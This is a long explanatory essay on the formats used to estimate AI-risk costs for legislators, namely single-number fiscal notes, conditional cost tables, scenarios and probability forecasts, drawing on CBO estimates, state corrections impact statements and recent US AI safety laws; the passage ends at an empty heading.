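# Conditional cost tables, scenarios and probability forecasts in briefing lawmakers on AI risk

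## What lawmakers are shown before they vote on AI

Legislators usually receive a few short papers before they vote on an artificial intelligence (AI) bill. One gives the bill's cost to the government, and others explain its text, list its supporters and opponents, or argue for or against it. The harm the bill is meant to prevent is much harder to estimate, because serious AI accidents are rare, the technology is new and nobody has kept good records for long. Analysts who try have four main formats to choose from: a single number, a table of costs for assumed numbers of incidents, a set of scenarios, or a probability forecast. The choice of format can change whether a bill looks worth its cost, even when the facts are the same.

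### Who briefs legislators

In the US, the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, and requires it to write an official cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full House or Senate committee approves. A cost estimate is Congress's version of a fiscal note, a short official statement of what a bill would cost the government, which legislators receive before they vote. CBO produces 600 to 800 of these a year, plus about 400 for uncontroversial bills that the House handles by a quick procedure. An estimate usually covers five or ten years of federal spending and revenue. For committee-approved bills, it also covers the cost of any duty the bill would put on states or private companies, which bear much of the burden of an AI safety law.

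Analysts at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) may not make recommendations to members, and *CBO Describes Its Cost-Estimating Process* calls their estimates "advisory only". The analysts estimate the cost of a bill as written, without guessing at amendments, and must by law explain the basis of each estimate. While a committee is still drafting a bill, CBO gives the committee's staff preliminary figures, which stay confidential until the proposal becomes public and do not go through the review that published estimates get. The first cost figure a committee chair hears for an AI bill may therefore be one that nobody outside can check.

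The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, explains policy questions to members and likewise avoids recommendations. The Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, does make recommendations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill from July 2026, it would report every year on the firms that check AI developers and recommend ways to keep those firms independent, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

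State legislatures divide this work differently. In Colorado, the nonpartisan legislative council staff write the fiscal notes and don't argue for or against bills. In California, committee staff analyze each bill before its hearing and have more freedom to weigh arguments and suggest amendments. Their cost estimates can be uneven. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, put the expenses of an advisory consortium between thousands and low tens of thousands of dollars. It listed the University of California's cost for a far larger job, running the planned public computing cluster CalCompute, as "unknown but potentially significant".

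Outside groups face none of these limits. They may advocate for a position and choose whichever format best supports it, and no budget act requires them to explain their methods. In August 2025 the advocacy organisation Encode and several co-signers sent the chair of California's Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter supporting SB 53 (Encode, 2025). Companies also advocate, sometimes by drafting bills themselves. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic has presented its own draft safety bill to members of Congress.

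### Four formats and one invented bill

An invented AI safety bill, called the example bill here, makes the formats easier to compare. It would cost $40 million a year. In this example, ordinary AI incidents have a median cost of $1 million and a mean cost of $7.4 million. A catastrophe would cost $1 billion, and the chance of one is 2% a year. All of these figures are invented.

| Format | What the reader gets | The example bill's invented facts in that format |
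|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | A single number for an uncertain quantity | "Catastrophes cost an expected $20 million a year" |
| Conditional table | The total cost for each of several assumed numbers of incidents, without saying how likely each number is | "If 10 ordinary incidents, then $74 million on average" |
| Scenario | A described possible future, without a claim that it will happen | "Thieves use an AI model to empty thousands of accounts overnight, and the loss comes to $1 billion" |
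| Probability forecast | A stated chance that a defined event will happen by a given date | "There is a 2% chance of a $1 billion catastrophe next year" |

Some analysts call the conditional table a conditional scaling table. A probability forecast can also be conditional, giving the chance that an event will happen if something else happens first, such as the passage of a law or the arrival of a new AI capability.

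### Frequency, severity and the tail

Risk analysts split a harm into frequency, meaning how often it happens, and severity, meaning how much it costs when it does. Frequency times average severity gives the expected value: the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the example bill's catastrophe the sum is short:

0.02 × $1 billion + 0.98 × $0 = $20 million a year.

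The median is the middle value when years are ranked by cost. Here it is zero, because no catastrophe happens in 98 years out of 100. The average is $20 million. Both figures are correct, though any actual year costs either nothing or $1 billion.

The median cost is still zero over a decade. With a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one. The median stays at zero until the chance of at least one catastrophe passes one half, which takes 35 years.

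The bill costs $40 million a year, and members who read the same invented figures can judge it differently. A member who goes by the median sees no catastrophe losses to prevent and a bill that buys nothing. A member who goes by the expected value sees $20 million in losses, so even a law that stopped every catastrophe would recover only half its cost that way and would have to make up the rest by preventing ordinary incidents. A member who pictures the billion-dollar loss sees very cheap insurance.

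The mean cost of the ordinary incidents is more than seven times the median, which suggests that losses are heavy-tailed, with a few very large ones making up most of the total. Suppose that costs are lognormal, a common assumption for losses, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Then about 84% of incidents cost less than the mean, the costliest 10% account for roughly three quarters of all the money lost, and the costliest 1% account for more than a third. An analyst with only twenty incidents on file has an 82% chance of having none from that top 1%. The average of the file will usually be too low, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the file alone.

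Probability forecasts need their own test, calibration, which measures how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. The test works well for rain and elections but slowly for rare events, because telling a true 2% chance from a true 4% chance takes several hundred forecasts with known outcomes.

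### Where the law sets the bar

Several AI laws now depend on judgements of this kind. California's SB 53, the earliest of the current state laws, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies. Each must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (Mayer Brown, 2025).

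The statutory definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition gives numeric thresholds for severity but not for probability. A company, a regulator and a court could all agree on the billion dollars and still disagree by a factor of a hundred on how probable a "material" risk has to be.

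The severity threshold is a political choice. In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee analysis gave it as more than 100 deaths, but by September another Assembly analysis gave it as 50 people killed or seriously injured. The $1 billion threshold did not change. Because that figure is a minimum, if catastrophic losses are also heavy-tailed, the average catastrophe that meets it costs more than $1 billion, perhaps much more, and the example bill's flat $1 billion is a simplification that understates the loss.

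Two other states have followed California. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares some key definitions with California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and went further by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. California has since added two acts, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a framework for AI auditors and independent verifiers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

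Congress has passed no equivalent. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The most detailed attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July and which is listed as pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would bar states from imposing new duties like those California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Its chances depend on the new Congress that begins in January, in which Democrats are set to hold both chambers (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

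The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill meant to fill the gap that SB 53 left around probability. It keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. This is close to comparing expected values. Licensed private verifiers would make the comparison for the very largest developers, using methods that they propose and a new under secretary of commerce approves.

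The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but the European Commission has published no method for calculating it, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall pointed out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

### Why AI strains all four formats

Part of the problem is a shortage of data, which may ease with time. New York's regulator will publish its first yearly report on safety incidents in 2028, and the incident reports behind it are exempt from the state's public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Analysts outside the regulator will see only anonymised totals. Even a long record would be little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If nobody knows whether the example bill's yearly chance is 2% or 0.2%, ten years without a catastrophe would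 barely help to settle it, because such a run would be 82% likely at 2% and 98% likely at 0.2%.

The incident record also goes out of date quickly. Incidents with one generation of models are weak evidence about the next, which can do more and has more users. The FRONTIER Act would account for this by revoking a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point on the similar grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A ten-year point estimate depends on assumptions about models that nobody has built yet. So does every row of a conditional table, because the average cost per incident may change.

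Thieves and weapons builders, unlike floods, study the defences and pick the weakest point, so past frequency is a poor guide to what they will do. Attacks can also cluster, because one success teaches others the method. The 18% figure for the example bill assumes that each year is independent of the last, and that assumption may well fail with hostile actors.

Some of the events named in the laws have never happened. No model has evaded its developer's control and then killed more than 50 people, so there is no frequency to measure. Scenario writers can describe such an event without a frequency, but forecasters have to estimate its probability from judgement, and experts' judgements on AI catastrophe differ widely.

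People can agree on a probability and still disagree about what it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 40% chance of rain leaves open exactly which event the 40% describes. "A 2% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means 2% for the whole industry, the example bill's calculation is correct, and the expected cost is $20 million a year. If it means 2% for each of five developers, independently, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10%, and the expected cost rises to $100 million a year. Whoever decides what the probability refers to therefore has real power over the result. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies left to choose the method could engage in "risk hacking", measuring their systems in whatever way puts them in a lower risk class.

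## Single-number estimates in fiscal notes

A fiscal note normally gives one number, so a budget analyst has to settle such questions before publishing. CBO (2025) explains in a primer on uncertainty that its policy is to give a point estimate for each bill, "a specific amount", rather than a range. How useful the estimate is to legislators depends on what the number represents.

### Why budget rules need one number

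Congress limits spending partly by adding up the estimated costs of its own laws. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) writes formal estimates to give members figures for enforcing budget rules or targets. According to CBO, the House and Senate Budget Committees enforce them.

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 shows why a range would not work. Under the act, the White House budget office keeps a running scorecard of how new laws change the deficit, as averages over five and ten years. A net cost at the end of the year triggers automatic cuts in other programs. The scorecard cannot record a cost of "between $50 million and $900 million". Somebody would have to pick a figure from the range, and a bill's sponsor and its opponents would pick different ones. The formula produces a required cut even when that cut is impractical. After the large tax and spending law of July 2025, CBO (2025)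 calculated that the rule would require $370 billion of cuts from a group of accounts with only about $120 billion open to cancellation.

The act's scorecard covers only revenue and direct spending, which is money that flows automatically once a law is in force. It leaves out money that Congress appropriates each year, which usually pays for an agency's staff. CBO shows that money on a separate line with a five-year total. For costs to private companies, CBO checks whether they exceed a yearly threshold, which was $198 million in 2023. On the front page of CBO's *S. 576, Railway Safety Act of 2023* (2024), the entry for these costs is only "Yes, Under Threshold".

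The example bill's estimate could therefore look quite different depending on who pays the invented $40 million a year. If the money comes from annual appropriations for federal inspectors, CBO would show $200 million over five years and put nothing on the scorecard. If AI developers pay it as compliance costs, the front page would show no dollar figure for it.

### Which middle?

CBO describes its estimates as generally reflecting "the middle of the distribution of the most likely budgetary outcomes". The phrase is ambiguous because the middle could be the median or the expected value. A reader who takes "most likely" literally would also exclude unlikely outcomes, such as a catastrophe, before finding the middle.

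For most bills the difference between the median and the mean is small. In 2012 the Supreme Court made it optional for states to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. CBO estimated what shares of the affected population lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, rather than predicting each state's decision, and aimed for the middle of the outcomes. With fifty states, errors about individual states tend to offset each other, so the median and the mean are close. CBO treats recessions similarly. Its economic projections include the average probability of a recession without predicting when one will occur, and the agency warns that its errors could be larger in a year when one does.

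Some programs do not average out like that, because they cost nothing until a trigger is met. CBO's analysts ran into this problem with farm loans in the mid-1990s. The loan rate in those programs works roughly as a floor price for a crop. If the market price drops below it, the government pays the difference. In an invented example, forecasters project corn at $4.00 a bushel, and a bill would raise the floor from $2.50 to $3.00. The projected price is above both floors, so a standard point estimate puts the cost of the bill at zero. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the price falls to $2.00, in which case the government would pay $1.00 a bushel instead of $0.50. The bill's expected cost is then 10% of the extra $0.50, or 5 cents a bushel, which comes to $500 million a year on a harvest of 10 billion bushels.

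*Calling the One-Sided Bet* (Jagger and Hull, 1997) uses "one-sided bet" for a change that costs nothing if the future follows the projection, but whose costs can move in only one direction if it doesn't. During the 1995–96 farm bill debate, CBO addressed this problem with probability scoring, which weights the possible outcomes by their chances. Congress later capped loan rates for grains and cotton. Congressional staff told CBO that Congress probably would not have done so without the savings shown in the new scores, and might well have raised the rates without the costs they showed. This account comes from CBO, which developed the method, so it may be a little favorable to the method, but it is still unusually direct evidence that the choice of scoring method can change a law.

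CBO now uses the approach for triggers in general. When a cost depends on whether an uncertain variable reaches a set level, the agency considers a range of outcomes and the probability of each, according to its *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (2020).

If the hypothetical example bill also created a federal fund that paid out the full $1 billion whenever a catastrophe happened, the fund's median cost over ten years would be zero, like that of the catastrophes themselves. Its expected cost at the hypothetical 2% a year would be $200 million, which is the figure CBO's method for triggers would give.

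For the budget as a whole, the expected value is the right choice, because expected values add up. If the government ran a hundred such funds, each with its own 2% risk, it would pay $2 billion in an average year, but the hundred medians would sum to zero. A legislator voting on one fund is in a different position, because that fund cannot cost $200 million.

### Eighty spills a year

One provision of the Railway Safety Act, a Senate bill that followed the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, would have created a fund to repay communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials from trains and trucks. Such spills are frequent enough to count, and CBO used Department of Transportation information to project about 80 a year, at an average response cost of about $230,000. CBO expected that most would probably cost less than that and that the worst could cost several times more.

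Eighty spills a year at $230,000 each would cost $18.4 million. But the government would pay only when the carrier and the community failed to agree on repayment. CBO had "no basis to predict" how often that would happen, so it assumed they would fail half the time. The government would then pay for 40 spills a year, or $9.2 million. After allowing for inflation and a slow start, CBO estimated a cost of $77 million over ten years.

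The spill count and the average cost come from records, but CBO states that it has no basis for the even chance that carriers would settle. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The fund would spend nothing if carriers always settled and about $154 million if they never did, and the published figure is halfway between the two.

Multiplying by the average cost of a spill, rather than the typical cost, was right for a budget because a few bad spills account for much of the total. The example bill has the same gap on a larger scale. Its ten ordinary incidents would total $10 million at the invented median cost, instead of $74 million.

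The same estimate shows how a safety bill looks when only government money is counted. CBO included the cost of about 150 detectors that spot overheating wheels and similar faults on commuter lines, at $400,000 each, and a federal office of about 25 people, at about $4 million a year. It put no value on avoided derailments. Safer trains would prevent only some spills, since trucks cause others, but CBO kept its count at about 80 a year for the whole decade.

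Most of the money in the estimate comes from fines. CBO expected much higher penalties to reduce violations but still bring in an extra $289 million over ten years, which is largely why it found that the bill would cut the deficit by $253 million. Railroads that break fewer rules pay fewer fines, so under this accounting, the better the law deters violations, the less money it appears to save. The same would be true of an AI safety law that relies on fines.

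### Pricing attacks with almost no history

CBO gives a single number even for terrorism, for which there are hardly any records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism insurance nearly disappeared in the US, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the act, the government helps insurers cover losses from a large attack, then recovers some or all of the money through surcharges on commercial policyholders. In 2014, a Senate bill proposed to extend the program for seven years.

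CBO acknowledges in *S. 2244 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014) that there is no reliable way to predict how much insured damage terrorists will cause in a given year. Its estimate is an expected value over outcomes ranging from zero to very large losses. CBO compares this figure to an insurance premium that would just cover the government's expected losses.

The weights in that average came largely from the insurance industry. CBO consulted actuaries and reviewed the models that insurers use to set terrorism premiums. Like hurricane models, these combine a judgement about which places an attacker might choose, the value of the property there, and the frequency of attacks of different sizes. Because there is so little history of attacks, many of the inputs are expert opinion, informed by attempted attacks that failed.

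On this basis CBO put average insured losses under the program at $2.1 billion a year, though it expected far lower losses in most years and a significant chance of none. The 2001 attacks would have caused about $35 billion in covered losses in 2014 dollars, so one attack on that scale every 17 years would account for the entire average. CBO assumed that such attacks would occur "very rarely, if at all", so much of the $2.1 billion had to come from smaller attacks. About $650 million of it came from nuclear, biological, chemical or radioactive attacks.

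Insured losses of $2.1 billion a year come to nearly $15 billion over seven years. To estimate federal spending, CBO excluded attacks with less than $100 million of insured losses, which would not trigger payments, and losses above the program's $100 billion cap. It subtracted each insurer's deductible, equal to 20% of certain premiums from the year before the attack, and the insurers' share of losses above the deductible, which would rise from 15% to 20% by 2020. That left $4.0 billion for the government, an average of about $570 million a year. CBO expected the government to spend $3.5 billion of this from 2015 to 2024 and about $460 million later, because insurers take years to settle claims after a disaster.

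CBO also expected the surcharges to bring in about $4.0 billion, all of it by 2024. The bill therefore reduced the deficit by $460 million in the ten-year window. CBO said the bill would not change the deficit over the program's full life. The $460 million saving equaled the spending that fell after the window closed.

The estimate also depends on an assumption about what future Congresses will do. Beider and Torregrosa (2020) explain in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* that the program saves the government money in expected value, mainly because the surcharges would more than recover its payments in all but exceptionally large attacks. The government still bears the risk of catastrophic losses, and it could also lose money if a future Congress, facing angry policyholders after an attack, changed the surcharges. A single net figure can show a saving without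 showing either risk.

The government has paid nothing so far because no certified act of terrorism has ever triggered the program (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Like ten quiet years for the example bill, this is only weak evidence that CBO's average was too high.

### The 2026 renewal

The current program expires at the end of 2027, and in 2026 Congress took up another extension, to 2034. The House Financial Services Committee approved its bill by 51 votes to 2 on 22 January. In its report of 19 March, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), the committee said it had asked CBO for a cost estimate but had not received one in time, and promised to adopt CBO's figure as its own whenever one came. At the January meeting, members had also rejected, by 49 votes to 2, an amendment to lower the federal share of losses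 to 70% and raise the size of attack that triggers payments. They voted without an official estimate of how these changes would affect what the government might have to pay.

On 29 June 2026, the bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Flood, put CBO's entry on the bill into the Congressional Record (2026). According to the entry, the bill would raise spending and revenue by "several billion dollars" and cut the deficit by more than $1 billion. The space for a link to a published estimate was blank. The House was using its fast procedure for uncontroversial bills, and CBO's *Legislation considered under suspension of the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2026) warns that for such bills the agency may have time to find the direction of an effect but not its size. The House passed the bill the same day by 373 votes to 15, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business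 for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026).

The Senate passed a different version without a recorded vote on 28 September, and the House schedule for the week of 7 December listed a vote on terrorism insurance, according to Newsroom America. By then, both chambers had passed some form of the program, under which the government shares losses of up to $100 billion. The House's official cost summary was a single sentence describing a saving.

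### When analysts have no number

State analysts often cannot find a number for what a bill would cost. Some call the cost indeterminate. Florida's panel on criminal justice costs uses "positive indeterminate" for a bill that will add prisoners in numbers nobody can estimate. Staff in some other states assume a number of cases and calculate what those would cost. "Indeterminate" is honest, but it can't be added to a budget total, so it counts as zero.

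Virginia's Criminal Sentencing Commission estimates how much a bill that could lengthen prison terms would cost the prisons. When the commission lacks the data, state law requires it to assign a minimum of $50,000, and that figure appears on the bill itself. In 2023 the commission could not quantify about 80% of bills, so the figure legislators saw on most of them was the legal default.

The rule keeps lawmakers from treating an unknown cost as zero, but $50,000 looks like an estimate. The figure is the same whether a bill would send one more person to prison or hundreds, and a member who doesn't know the rule cannot tell that it is a placeholder. A new felony of fraud by AI voice cloning would likely get this figure, because there are no past convictions to count.

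### What a fiscal note prices in an AI bill

Fiscal notes on AI bills estimate the cost of what the government will have to do. The analysis of California's SB 53 lists the advisory consortium and the CalCompute cluster as costs to the state. A fiscal analysis does not estimate the cost of the billion-dollar catastrophes that are the reason for the law. In New York, a bill's sponsor states its fiscal implications in a memo, so the figure comes from the bill's chief advocate.

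The federal FRONTIER Act is still in committee, so CBO is not yet required to give Congress an estimate of it. The railway estimate is a fair guide to what one would contain. CBO would estimate the cost of salaries for the new under secretary's office and a small sum for the Government Accountability Office's yearly reports. It would count any fines as revenue and check developers' compliance costs against the threshold. The bill leaves the verifiers and the under secretary to work out the methods for judging risk, and CBO lists such broad drafting as a common source of uncertainty. When a 2019 bill ordered a study of the condition of US public schools, CBO assumed that officials would use surveys and inspect a sample of schools. If it had assumed extensive site visits, its estimate for the same bill would have been higher.

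Leaving out avoided harm makes sense because a cost estimate covers the federal budget, and a catastrophe that empties private bank accounts mostly costs people other than the Treasury. CBO estimated the cost of terrorism only because the government had promised to pay part of the losses. If Congress created a federal backstop for AI catastrophes, CBO would have to estimate their probability, presumably using information from insurers and experts as it did in 2014. Oddly, it would have no reason to do so for a law to prevent the same catastrophes. CBO's work on terrorism also weakens the claim that AI risk is too uncertain for a budget office to estimate.

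Without the extra fund, and if the money were direct spending, members would see a cost of $400 million over ten years for the example bill. The estimate would leave out the $200 million of expected catastrophe losses and any savings on ordinary incidents. These figures are invented, but an estimate for a real bill would have the same omissions.

AI enters CBO's numbers through the economic projections behind its budget baseline, the forecast of spending and revenue under current law. The agency assumes that AI will add about 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, which makes the economy about 1% more productive after ten years than it would otherwise be. CBO publishes rules of thumb for how the deficit changes when an assumption like this turns out wrong. It measures a bill's effects on direct spending and revenue against the baseline, so each such estimate is the difference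 between what its 2025 primer calls "two uncertain elements". By convention, most cost estimates also leave out a bill's effect on the overall size of the economy. The official number therefore usually reflects neither an opponent's claim that an AI safety law would slow growth nor a supporter's claim that it would prevent a disaster.

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions reported that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs, or roughly three in five, in ten years. The staff got this number by asking ChatGPT to estimate from federal job descriptions how much of each occupation machines could replace.

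A chatbot's estimate is a weak basis for a headline number because it can shift with the wording of the question, and because a machine's ability to do a job doesn't determine whether or when an employer will buy it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with CBO's. If three in five workers lost their jobs and found no others while output stayed the same, the remaining two in five would each have to produce two and a half times as much. CBO expects AI to add about 1% to productivity over the same length of time. Part of the gap arises because the committee staff counted the jobs AI could replace while CBO projected what it expects to happen, but a member who sees only the two numbers can't know that.

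### The case for ranges

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term "dueling certitudes" for exact predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. It is one of several habits he described in a 2011 article, *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*. Another is "conventional certitude", a prediction that people accept as accurate although it may not be, and his main example was CBO. In March 2010 the agency told Congress that the pending health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and it gave no range around the figure. It gave a broad range, as a share of the economy, only for the following decade, although the estimate for the first ten years must also have been uncertain.

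Manski argues that an analyst has to assume more to get a more precise answer, and that the added assumptions make the answer less credible. The railway estimate illustrates this. Based on the spill records alone, the fund's cost could be anywhere from nothing to about $154 million. CBO narrowed that range to $77 million by assuming the even chance, for which it had no evidence. Manski would have CBO publish a low and a high score, for instance the amounts that the cost has a 10% and a 90% chance of staying under.

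That would be a clear improvement for ordinary spending bills, but rare disasters are harder. The table applies it to the example bill's fund, using the invented figures of a 2% yearly chance and a $1 billion loss.

| Years counted | Chance of no catastrophe | Median cost | Expected cost | Range from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | $0 | $20 million | $0 to $0 |
| 5 | 90% | $0 | $100 million | $0 to $0 |
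| 10 | 82% | $0 | $200 million | $0 to $1 billion |

Over one year or five, the range is zero to zero, so a reader would conclude that the fund costs nothing. Over ten years the top of the range rises to $1 billion, though the yearly risk is the same. The top of a wider range, from 1% to 99%, would be at least $1 billion in every row. A range can therefore hide a possible catastrophe more completely than the expected value does, and its width and the number of years it covers matter as much as whether to include one.

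CBO has responded by keeping the single number and describing the uncertainty in words. The first page of its estimates now lists areas of significant uncertainty, which for the railway bill included the frequency and severity of emergencies. *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*, from the National Taxpayers Union, a group that advocates lower taxes and spending, counts that layout as progress but notes that most people still take away the dollar figure. The descriptions also give little sense of how large the uncertainty is. CBO warned that spending on spills could be "higher or lower" than its estimate, especially if costly ones came more often than expected, but did not say by how much.

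Manski was one of the outside reviewers of an early draft of the 2025 primer. CBO thanks him in it but keeps the point estimate, and none of the primer's worked examples includes an interval. Manski acknowledges that there is a practical case for giving one number. He retells a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly answered an economist's forecast with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Some officials also worry that ranges would reduce trust in them, a concern researchers have tested in experiments.

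The scorecard's arithmetic allows CBO to print a range beside the figure that goes on it. The larger obstacle is the extra work, because CBO has only days for some of its estimates and a range takes more evidence than a single number. For a rare event, the range also depends on the same uncertain probability as the expected value. Suppose nobody knows whether the yearly chance of the event in the example bill is 2% or 0.2%, both invented figures. The fund's expected cost over ten years is then either $200 million or $20 million, and at 0.2% the 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are both zero even over the full decade.

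## Tables of the form "if N incidents, then cost X"

A conditional table shows what a harm would cost if it happened once, ten times or a hundred times, so an analyst can use one without estimating how likely the harm is. Budget offices have used such tables for years, mostly for bills that create new crimes, because nobody knows in advance how many people the courts will convict.

### States that price a new crime by the case

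The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Report on the Calculation of Corrections Impact Statements* (2023) looked at what 19 other states do when analysts cannot tell how many people a bill would send to prison. Eight write that the cost cannot be determined. Six (Colorado, Kansas, Kentucky, Nevada, Oregon and Rhode Island) may assume a number of offenders and calculate the cost. Iowa, Ohio and South Carolina give the cost of one conviction or one prisoner and leave the reader to multiply. The commission could not establish what the other two do. Virginia's own $50,000 default is close to the cost of one prisoner for one year, so it is in effect a conditional table with only the first row.

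Iowa's fiscal analysts used the per-case method for a 2023 bill on drivers who flee the police. They did not know how many extra convictions would follow, so they listed the average cost to the state of one offense at each level. An aggravated misdemeanor costs $5,000 to $9,600 and a Class D felony costs $9,500 to $17,400. The low figures cover court time and probation, and the high ones cover a jury trial, a public defender, prison and parole. The bill moved one kind of fleeing from aggravated misdemeanor to Class D felony, so a legislator can calculate that each such conviction would cost the state roughly $4,500 to $7,800 more.

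The Kentucky General Assembly's *Corrections impact statement* statute, which took effect in June 2011, requires analysts to first try to estimate the cost of a new crime from data on similar crimes. If that is impractical or impossible, they may estimate the cost for 10 people and for 100 people. In January 2012, the Kentucky Department of Corrections' *Corrections Impact Statement Senate Bill 63* gave costs for 1, 10 and 100 felons.

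In February 2026 the department applied the format to an AI bill, which would make it a felony to spread certain deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of a person). The sentence would be one to five years. The Kentucky Department of Corrections' *Corrections Impact Statement* (2026) gave these costs, rounded here:

| People convicted | Cost if each serves one year | Cost if each serves five years |
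|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,976 | $84,878 |
| 10 | $169,756 | $848,782 |
| 100 | $1.7 million | $8.5 million |

The original gives every amount to the cent, although nobody knows which row will apply. It also gives no time period, so a reader cannot tell whether 100 convictions means 100 a year or 100 in total.

Above the table, the department ticked the box rating the overall effect "minimal to moderate", meaning under $1 million. The costs in the bottom row exceed $1 million even with the shortest sentences. Twelve people serving five years each would cost more than $1 million, as would 59 people serving one year each. The rating therefore depends on a forecast of the number of convictions, which the statement does not explain.

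The statement's only indication of how often the offense might occur is a comparison group of 258 inmates and 462 people under supervision for crimes related to obstruction of justice. Two years earlier, the Kentucky Department of Corrections' *Corrections Impact Statement* (2024) had covered a similar deepfake offense in a bill from the same lead sponsor. It gave the cost of only one felon and compared the offense to harassment and stalking, for which the state had no one in custody and 159 people under supervision. The cost per felon barely changed between the two statements, but the number of inmates in the comparison group went from zero to 258.

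A 2023 Virginia bill would have replaced the $50,000 default for new felonies with a formula that multiplied an assumed number of prisoners by twice the yearly cost of a prisoner. The Senate sent the bill to the commission for study. The commission took the assumed number to be the average number of people imprisoned per offense in the same felony class. It objected that offenses within a class differ widely and that the formula ignored the length of sentences. It also found no other state with such a formula in its statutes. As written, the bill would have made the assumed number almost zero, because it divided 1 by the number of felonies in the class times the number of people imprisoned for them.

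### A tenth of a point at a time

The Congressional Budget Office publishes a conditional table for the whole economy. Its "rules of thumb" give the change in the federal deficit if one economic variable differs from the agency's forecast by 0.1 percentage point every year. CBO (2024) gave these amounts for 2025 to 2034, when it projected total deficits of $20.0 trillion:

| If, every year, | Then ten-year deficits rise by |
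|---|---|
| productivity grows 0.1 point more slowly | $304 billion |
| the labor force grows 0.1 point more slowly | $142 billion |
| interest rates are 0.1 point higher | $324 billion |
| inflation and interest rates are both 0.1 point higher | $263 billion |

The first row, on productivity, covers a change of 0.1 percentage point a year, the same amount that CBO expects AI to add to productivity growth. If that gain never came, the budget effect would be the amount in that row, about $300 billion in the 2024 edition. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) puts the four effects between $166 billion and $379 billion for 2027 to 2036.

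CBO also tested how far the table's figures can be scaled up by comparing simple multiplication with the results of its fuller models. The productivity rule holds for changes of up to about half a point in either direction, and the rules for interest rates and inflation hold up to a full point. Larger changes require a new analysis. Readers cannot safely add two rows together, because slower productivity and a smaller labor force affect each other. The result depends on timing as well. If labor force growth is off by 0.5 point in 2034 alone, the average yearly difference is about half of 0.1 point, but the effect on the deficit is much less than half the amount in the table.

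Readers with their own views about the economy can enter a change in any of the four variables into a CBO workbook and get the agency's estimate of the effect on the deficit.

The agency warns that the 0.1 point is not an estimate of its own likely error, which it gives separately. In the 2024 edition, it gave a two-thirds chance that the economy would grow between −0.2% and 2.9% that year. That range is about 30 times as wide as the step in the table, so few readers would mistake the step for a forecast. Kentucky's rows of 10 and 100 look much more like predictions.

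### One bomb in Atlanta

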